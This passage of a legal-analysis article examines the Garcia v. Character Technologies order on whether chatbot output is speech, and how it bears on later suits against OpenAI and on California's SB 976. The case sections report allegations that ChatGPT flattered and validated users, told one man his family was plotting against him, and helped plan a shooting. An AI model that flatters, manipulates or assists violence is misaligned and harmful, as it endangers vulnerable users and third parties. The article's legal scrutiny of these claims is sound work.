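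The settlement in *Garcia* does not decide whether chatbot output is protected speech. In *Arizona v. California*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the Supreme Court that a settlement normally stops the parties from bringing the same claim against each other again, but settles none of the underlying issues unless they clearly meant it to. That case was a dispute over Colorado River water, and part of it depended on who owned some land next to the Fort Yuma Reservation. The Quechan Tribe had claimed compensation from the United States over that land and accepted $15 million in 1983. Arizona and California argued that the tribe had given up its title by taking the money. The Court disagreed because it was unclear whether the $15 million was payment for land the government had taken, and therefore owned, or for trespassing on land that still belonged to the tribe.

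Justice Ginsburg relied on a tax case, *United States v. International Building Co.* (1953), in which the government and a taxpayer had agreed that no tax was owed for three particular years. The Supreme Court let the government challenge the same depreciation figures for later years because the first court had only accepted the parties' agreement, without knowing the reasons for it. The *Garcia* settlement, whose terms are secret, is at least as hard to interpret.

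Character Technologies, Google and whoever buys the app out of bankruptcy can therefore argue in any other case that a chatbot's output is speech. Other families can also dispute the point Garcia lost, that the company may rely on its users' rights, because a ruling cannot bind people who had no part in the case.

### Did the settlement erase it?

A settlement ends a lawsuit but does not cancel the judge's earlier decisions. In a case from Puerto Rico, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit wrote that settling ordinarily leads to dismissal of the action, "but not to vacatur of the orders already issued". Vacatur is the formal cancelling of a decision, and someone has to ask for it.

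Losing parties who settle often want the decision against them cancelled, because a settlement also ends their chance of winning on appeal. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). A lender had lost in a federal appeals court in a dispute over a bankrupt shopping centre in Idaho. It persuaded the Supreme Court to hear the case, settled before the argument, and then asked the justices to cancel the decision against it. They unanimously refused. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a party who loses the chance to appeal through bad luck deserves relief, but that the decision against the lender was "not unreviewable, but simply unreviewed by his own choice". He added that other people also have an interest in precedents, which do not belong to the litigants whose cases produced them.

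In *Bonner Mall*, Scalia allowed vacatur in "exceptional circumstances" but said that a settlement clause calling for it doesn't qualify. He was writing about appeals courts vacating the decisions of lower courts. A trial judge can also vacate her own final order under Rule 60(b), and in Florida she would have to follow the Eleventh Circuit's reading of *Bonner Mall*, which permits vacatur more readily than Scalia's language suggests.

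That reading comes from an insurance dispute, *Hartford Casualty Insurance Company v. Crum & Forster Specialty Insurance Company*. A federal judge in Miami ruled against Hartford in 2012. While Hartford's appeal was pending, the Eleventh Circuit twice sent the parties to mediation, and in January 2015 they agreed to settle on condition that a court vacated the rulings. The Miami judge refused because the parties had chosen to settle. Tjoflat (2016) wrote for the appeals court that this was a mistake, since every settlement is voluntary and the exception would then never apply. Judges should instead weigh what the settlement saves the parties and the courts against what the public loses with the precedent. The public lost little in *Hartford*, because the rulings concerned state contract law and came from a trial judge, and the appeals court vacated them itself.

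Tjoflat drew on two other appeals courts that had allowed vacatur. In *Motta v. District Director of INS* (1995), the federal immigration service had agreed to settle only if a ruling it considered dangerous was vacated. The First Circuit accepted this, partly because the service was in court so often that the precedent mattered more to it than the individual case. The Second Circuit allowed vacatur in a 1998 trademark dispute over baseball cards, but it has not treated a conditional settlement as enough on its own. Sack (2008), in *ATSI Communications v. The Shaar Fund, Ltd*, explained why the court had refused a joint request to vacate a trial judge's decision even though the settlement depended on vacatur.

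The defendants in *Garcia* would have had a respectable argument under *Hartford*. They settled through mediation, and Character Technologies, like the immigration service in *Motta*, had reason to worry about other lawsuits. They could also have pointed out that Judge Conway had refused to let them appeal early. Garcia's lawyers could have answered that the defendants were free to appeal after a final judgment, and that in both *Hartford* and *Motta* an appeal was already pending and the appeals court had prompted the settlement talks. The *Garcia* ruling is also worth more to the public than the insurance ruling in *Hartford* because it concerns a new constitutional question, though it would be worth more if the judge had answered that question.

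No vacatur is on record, so a lawyer can cite the order without warning that a court has cancelled it. Vacatur would have changed little outside the case, because its legal purpose, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Camreta*, is to strip a decision of its binding effect, and this order had none there. The order would have stayed in the databases, and lawyers could still have quoted it, but with the word "vacated" attached, which would have hurt its credibility.

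### How persuasive is it?

A judge who doesn't have to follow the order may still find it convincing. Its main advantage is that it came early. Bloomberg Law called it a "first-of-its-kind ruling" on the day it appeared, and a judge facing a new question will usually want to know what the last judge did. Judge Conway also heard from both sides before ruling. She had four motions, three responses, three replies and an outside brief, and she held a hearing. But much of the written argument was about Google's role and the founders' ties to Florida. For the parties' arguments about speech, the order cites only the company's motion, Garcia's response and the company's reply.

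The speech passage has obvious weaknesses. It is short, and FIRE calls its First Amendment analysis "cursory". The judge took the central question from one justice's remarks about a different technology and gave no test that another judge could apply. No higher court reviewed the passage.

In February 2026, the patient and the hospital group in *W.W. v. Orlando Health*, the decision Judge Conway cited for waiting, also agreed to end their case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Orlando Health Patient Drops Lawsuit Over Website Tracking Tools* (2026). Both judges had put off a hard question until they had more information, and both cases ended before they answered it. That doesn't make waiting wrong, but a judge who reads "at this stage" in the order should not expect to find a later ruling that answers the question.

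Other parts of the order deserve more weight than its best-known sentence. The ruling that the company can rely on its users' rights is a definite holding based on Supreme Court decisions. The product ruling is also definite and includes a limit that other judges can apply, but it concerns Florida law, and Judge Conway acknowledged that courts were split on similar questions. The speech ruling is useful mainly as an example of a judge finding the defendants' argument incomplete.

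### How Judge Conway cited a weaker authority

The order itself shows a good way to cite a decision of this kind. To support her product ruling, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a case from her own district about the dating app Grindr. The plaintiff objected to design choices such as the lack of age detection and a screen that showed the nearest users first. The passage Judge Conway quoted distinguishes those choices from what users wrote to each other, and she went on to make a similar distinction for Character.AI.

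She was quoting a report and recommendation, a draft ruling that a magistrate judge prepares for a district judge to adopt, change or reject. According to footnote 10 of the order, Grindr objected to this one, no district judge adopted it, and the parties then agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice. The recommendation formally has less standing than the *Garcia* order, which a district judge signed and put into effect.

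Judge Conway still cited it, which was proper. She placed it after *Brookes v. Lyft*, the Florida trial court decision she mainly relied on, used it for its reasoning, and disclosed what had later happened to it. Anyone who cites *Garcia* can do the same. The disclosure matters because a case name and year don't show whether a decision has been upheld on appeal.

### Three ways to cite it

The order, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida on 21 May 2025, is published as *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157 (M.D. Fla. 2025). Some briefs and databases instead cite it by its Westlaw number, 2025 WL 1461721. Publication in the Federal Supplement, which prints selected trial court decisions, makes the order easier to find but no more binding.

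Suppose a parent sues a different chatbot company in the Middle District of Florida, and the case goes to another judge. The company moves to dismiss on free-speech grounds, and the parent's lawyer wants to cite the order against the motion.

- A fair sentence: "On a motion to dismiss, another judge of this district was 'not prepared to hold' that a chatbot's output is speech; the case settled before any appeal."
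- An overstated one: "This Court has held that chatbot output is not protected speech, and that holding controls here."

The overstated version repeats the headline writers' mistake and also treats the ruling as binding. Its use of "This Court" is misleading in a subtler way. Judge Conway could use the phrase about her own 2014 ruling, but in a brief to a colleague it suggests that the district's judges decided something together. The fair version still helps the parent somewhat, because the new judge will be considering the same kind of motion, in the same district, under the same appeals court. It would help much less after discovery, because the judge would then have evidence about how the chatbot works, and Judge Conway's order was made without any.

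The order would not bind the Eleventh Circuit, whose judges decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge. They do have to follow their own court's earlier published decisions, including *Otto*, one of the two cases behind the phrase "speech is speech". A company might overstate the order's weight there, because Character Technologies won the argument in *Garcia* that it could assert its users' rights.

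- A fair sentence: "One district court let a chatbot company assert its users' 'purported' right to receive output, but declined to hold on the pleadings that the output is speech."
- An overstated one: "*Garcia* recognises that users have a First Amendment right to receive what a chatbot writes."

The overstated version leaves out Judge Conway's word "purported". An opponent would quickly notice the omission, and the appeals court would then have reason to distrust the rest of the brief.

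California's state courts matter because much of the litigation is there. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, reports that families' lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025 alone, and that other pending cases against the company include strict product liability claims. A plaintiff in such a case might cite the order's product ruling.

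- A fair sentence: "A federal court applying Florida law allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app, so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it."
- An overstated one: "Courts have established that AI chatbots are products subject to strict liability."

The second sentence refers to "courts", though the ruling came from one trial judge. It also omits that the judge was interpreting another state's law and that the ruling was limited to defects in the app. A California judge deciding a claim under California law would look first to California decisions. On free speech, California trial judges may consider lower federal courts' readings of the First Amendment but need not follow them.

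California trial courts must follow the published decisions of the state's appeals courts, including *McCollum v. CBS*, the case about Ozzy Osbourne's songs. A plaintiff could use Judge Conway's doubts to argue that *McCollum* doesn't apply, because people wrote and sang those lyrics and no person composed the chatbot's replies. The company would answer that *McCollum* is a binding decision on suicide and the First Amendment, and that a question a Florida judge left unanswered is no reason to depart from it. The plaintiff's better argument is the distinction *McCollum* itself draws between a record and live interaction.

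## How the order is being used in later cases

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided, in a lawsuit over a death or injury, whether a chatbot's output is speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* reported in July that courts had given no definitive guidance, and no later ruling seems to have changed that. Character Technologies settled Garcia's suit and several like it, and its bankruptcy filing generally freezes private lawsuits against it. The main cases that could decide the question are now against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

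| Case | Court | Latest step | Whether output is speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (defamation) | Georgia state court | OpenAI won in May 2025 | Not decided |
| Suit over a killing and suicide in one family | Federal court, Northern California | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it, April 2026 | Not decided |
| Florida State University shooting | Federal court, Florida | Widow opposed OpenAI's motion to dismiss, October 2026 | No ruling reported |
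| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, including *Raine* | California state court, San Francisco | Still under way, December 2026 | No ruling reported |
| Suits by state attorneys general | Several courts | Most filed in October 2026 | No ruling reported |
| Meta, TikTok and Google against California's SB 976 | Federal court, Northern California | Judge refused to block the law, August 2026 | Concerns feeds, not chatbots |

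Judges in the chatbot cases lack an option that judges in social media cases often use to avoid deciding whether content is protected speech, which is to rule for the company under Section 230 because other people wrote the posts. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that no chatbot company had yet invoked that statute. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that decades of Section 230 rulings had "short-circuited" the analysis of whether online activity is speech at all.

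### Rulings that only seem to answer the question

In *Walters*, ChatGPT had made up an account that named a radio host as an embezzler. Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in the same month as the *Garcia* order. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she held that the statement had no defamatory meaning, that Walters could not show negligence or actual malice, and that he could not recover damages. Actual malice is the *Sullivan* standard of knowing or reckless falsehood, which later cases extended to public figures.

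Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the two decisions and reads the Georgia one as suggesting that chatbot output could be expressive speech. That inference is reasonable but weakly supported. Walters also lost on defamatory meaning and damages, and OpenAI had no reason to object to a standard that favours defendants. Judge Cason did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's sentence was OpenAI's speech, a user's or nobody's.

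The activist Robby Starbuck's newer defamation suit against Google could bring a court closer to that problem. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, includes actual malice and discovery among its main issues. Actual malice depends on what somebody knew about a false statement, and with an LLM, nobody may have known the statement existed. A judge would have to decide whose state of mind counts, perhaps that of employees who learned of the falsehood and didn't correct it. The judge could settle that question of human responsibility without deciding whether the output is speech.

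In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The dispute was about whether a federal court should step aside for related cases in state court, and Seeborg kept the suit because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims. This ruling is easier to misread because its result sounds like *Garcia*, though the issue was different.

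The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that ChatGPT allegedly told the man, Soelberg, that his friends were trying to kill him and his mother was spying on him. The suit blames OpenAI for designing ChatGPT to flatter and validate users, and includes claims for negligence and failure to warn.

ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users would be hard to classify under Judge Conway's limit on product claims. It looks like a design feature because it operates whatever the subject, but OpenAI cannot remove it without changing what ChatGPT writes. Volokh told Bloomberg Government that emotional manipulation does not set chatbots apart, since "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative". That is a good answer to a complaint about moving dialogue but a weaker one to a complaint about flattery, because a novel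 does not adapt to agree with its reader's latest fears.

### The Florida State University shooting

The closest test of the order is in a federal court in Florida. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. One victim's widow sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped the gunman plan it.

OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow responded in October that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. Her response suggests that OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense.

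Columbia Journalism Review had already described the companies in both this case and *Garcia* as claiming speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker" as part of their defence. The defendants in *Garcia* relied instead on their users' rights. OpenAI has good reason to do the same, because it would then not have to call advice to a murderer its own expression.

Law360's summaries of the two filings do not mention *Garcia*, but each side can use it. The widow can point out that a federal judge in Florida, at the same stage of a similar case, declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The defense can note that the order does not bind the new judge and that its sentence about speech gives her no test to apply to ChatGPT.

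Judge Conway's ruling on duty may help the widow more, because OpenAI's reported arguments are about foreseeability and warnings. If the new judge reads *McCain*, the Florida decision about the buried electric cable, as Conway did, the widow can argue that releasing ChatGPT created a foreseeable risk that OpenAI could control.

The facts are harder for the widow than they were for Garcia. Sewell was the user, and Garcia alleged that the company knew its app was dangerous to children like him. The widow's husband was a third party, and he died after another person decided to murder him. Courts have usually treated such an intervening decision as a reason to find no duty, as in *James v. Meow Media* and *Zamora*. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court also refused to hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a man whom a patient later shot. OpenAI will argue that a software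 company should not have a duty that a psychiatrist treating a patient did not have.

The widow's best reply is that ChatGPT received the gunman's messages, whereas a game maker never hears from the player and so has no warning about him in particular. How much this helps her depends on what the gunman typed and whether any OpenAI system flagged it or any employee noticed it. Discovery could answer those questions, but she will reach it only if her allegations on these points are specific enough to survive the motion.

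Judge Conway's product ruling would help the widow less. Florida lets injured bystanders sue over defective products, so it would not matter that someone other than her husband was using ChatGPT. But facts that ChatGPT gave the gunman would count as content under Conway's limit, much like the mushroom guide's advice in *Winter*. The lack of a system for detecting a planned attack would look more like a design defect, though she would have to show that such a system would have prompted someone to act in time.

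OpenAI also has a policy argument. The Free Speech Center warns that civil lawsuits may restrict what users can get from AI more than any legislature does, because developers facing broad liability for advice would limit what their chatbots say, removing some of the most useful information first. This concern is serious for factual answers, which millions of people want for harmless reasons, but it is weaker against a rule that covers only users who have revealed an intention to kill.

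Even a final ruling in this case might not settle the speech question. The judge could find that OpenAI owed no duty under Florida law and dismiss the suit without addressing the First Amendment, or could assume that the output is speech and decide whether an exception applies.

A second case may follow the same path. Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman injured in the shooting (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*), sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Her claims would meet the same objection about third parties, but she can testify about her own injuries, and the lawyers on both sides will be able to use the first judge's decision.

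### *Raine* and the other California suits

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also pointed to his statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

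This causation defence could complicate a later argument about speech. OpenAI cites ChatGPT's replies in its favour. The more it credits its own safety work for those replies, the easier it is to argue that people at the company chose what ChatGPT would say about suicide. Under a test based on human choice, this would help OpenAI show that the replies were speech, but it would also help the family argue that the company was responsible for the other replies.

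*Raine* is now one of many cases before the same court. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) on coordination lists it alongside other suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says the suits arise from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and come from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego. The title reflects how the families framed their claims and does not mean that a judge has found ChatGPT to be a product.

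Coordination makes the first ruling on speech more important, because one judge's decision on a demurrer (California's version of a motion to dismiss) could affect many families at once. That judge would give far more weight to *McCollum*, the California decision about Ozzy Osbourne's songs, than to *Garcia*.

The suits were still under way on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on Charbel Habib, a father from Lebanon. His 15-year-old son, Mathias, had talked with ChatGPT about eudaimonia, the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life. Habib said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

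This is a complaint about an idea, so if a California judge adopted Judge Conway's limit, Habib could not win on strict product liability by showing that the idea was harmful. He would need to identify a defect in ChatGPT that did not depend on the subject of the conversation, such as a failure to interrupt a long conversation with a child who was becoming more distressed.

### The attorneys general

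State governments have joined families in suing OpenAI. Florida sued first, and eight more states followed on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits are separate but share lawyers and large identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble claims the states had recently settled with Meta. Texas then filed a consumer-protection suit, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

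None of these cases has yet produced a ruling on a speech defence. When one does, the order will be most relevant in Florida, where the Attorney General is suing partly under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the statute behind Garcia's consumer-protection claim. Florida could cite the survival of that claim to argue that a chatbot's own statements can support an allegation of deception, though Judge Conway did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such statements.

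The states can avoid much of the speech question by suing over what OpenAI told the public about safety. People at the company wrote those statements, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But the Texas suit also alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice, and that claim depends on what the chatbot says. It would raise free-speech concerns more directly than Garcia's did, because a government is choosing which advice to penalise.

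Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's suit gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows legislators what they might prohibit. That model includes naming OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, which Texas has also done. The Tech Justice Law Project believes Judge Conway's refusal to release Character.AI's founders from the case has implications for future cases. But the refusal was provisional, so it offers little support for suing Altman personally.

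### Personalised feeds under SB 976

The most developed recent reasoning on whether an automated system's choices are speech comes from lawsuits over SB 976, a California social media law. The law bars platforms from giving children personalised feeds, which select posts using data about the user, unless a parent consents or the platform does not know that the user is a minor. It also limits these feeds to one hour a day by default, though parents can change the limit. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, sued separately and asked for preliminary injunctions, which would have blocked parts of the law while the suits continued.

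On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all three motions in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He began with *Clark*, the case about demonstrators sleeping in parks, and required the companies to show that their feeds were expressive. Each company described its message as roughly "we think you will find this content interesting". Davila answered that the companies' algorithms predicted what would keep a user engaged, and that the companies did not decide what was interesting, so a feed was "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests.

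The companies replied that their employees make expressive choices when they build and monitor the algorithms, such as making engagement the goal. Davila was not persuaded, though he acknowledged that *Moody* had not decided when an algorithmic feed is expressive. The federal appeals court above him had described a range, from feeds that express a platform's message to feeds that reflect users' own preferences, and he placed these feeds near the user-preference end.

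The ruling closely resembles *Garcia*. Both judges looked for expression, considered Justice Barrett's doubts about algorithms and ruled only for the current stage of the case. But Davila explained who had the burden of proof and why, and he had information about how each company's feed worked. Proof that people designed and monitored the algorithms did not help the companies in his case, so evidence might not have saved Character Technologies either.

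Mike Masnick criticizes the ruling in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). He objects that a few courts have treated a question from Justice Barrett as a rule, though she raised it without full briefing and didn't answer it. He also finds it incoherent to protect a platform's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one.

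Masnick is right about Barrett, and the same criticism applies to Judge Conway. He is less fair to Davila, who could also rely on *Clark* and the appeals court's decision. Masnick also repeats a mistake found in many headlines about *Garcia*. He writes that, on Davila's view, feeds "deserve no First Amendment protections", but Davila found only that the companies had not yet shown their feeds to be expressive.

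His objection about removing and recommending is stronger. A tabloid editor may choose every story by guessing what will sell, and the First Amendment still protects the newspaper. Davila's best answer is in a brief he quotes, which says the companies' choices are designed "to evaluate users, not messages". The editor has at least read the stories, whereas a feed that promotes whatever similar users watched may involve no judgment about what a post says.

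### Why a chatbot is different from a feed

A feed arranges posts that people have already written, while a chatbot composes the text. The posts remain speech even if a court rules that the arrangement is not, and under SB 976 a child can still search for them or see them in another order. If a court held that a chatbot's output was not speech, a state could restrict the words themselves, and readers might not be able to find them anywhere else.

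If protection depends on readers' interests, the case for protecting chatbot output is stronger than the case for protecting the order of posts in a feed. That order tells a reader very little, while a chatbot's reply can explain an argument or tell a story. The result may be the opposite if speech requires a human speaker, because posts in a feed usually have authors with their own rights, and there may be no person who meant what the chatbot wrote.

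Davila's mirror comparison also fits chatbots only partly. Companies tune LLMs by rating their replies, often for accuracy, tone or safety, so the process evaluates messages as well as users. A company that teaches its chatbot to discourage suicide has made a choice about content, which it would not do by merely predicting clicks. The comparison fits better when a company has tuned its chatbot mainly to keep people talking, as Garcia alleged of Character.AI. A lawyer who cites the SB 976 ruling against a chatbot company would therefore need evidence about how the company tuned its model.

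### Laws written for chatbots

A challenge to a chatbot statute could raise the question of whether chatbot output is speech more directly than a lawsuit over a death. In October 2025 California adopted a law requiring chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to take steps to limit the sexually explicit content minors see. No 2026 ruling on this law or another chatbot statute appears to have decided the question.

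Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. It would settle whether a chatbot is a product, a question Judge Conway had to work out from older cases. It could not remove a First Amendment defence, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

Branum, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Bloomberg Government that if courts left chatbot output unprotected, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. A court would have a far more sympathetic reason to protect output in that case than in Garcia's, because the state would be dictating a viewpoint to adults. California's law sets rules about suicide and sexual material for minors, and a court could uphold some of them even if it held that the output was speech.

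Challenges to statutes also reach appeals courts sooner. Federal law lets a party appeal immediately when a judge grants or refuses a preliminary injunction, without the permission that Character Technologies failed to get. If a chatbot company seeks a preliminary injunction against a state law, whichever side loses can appeal the speech question before trial.
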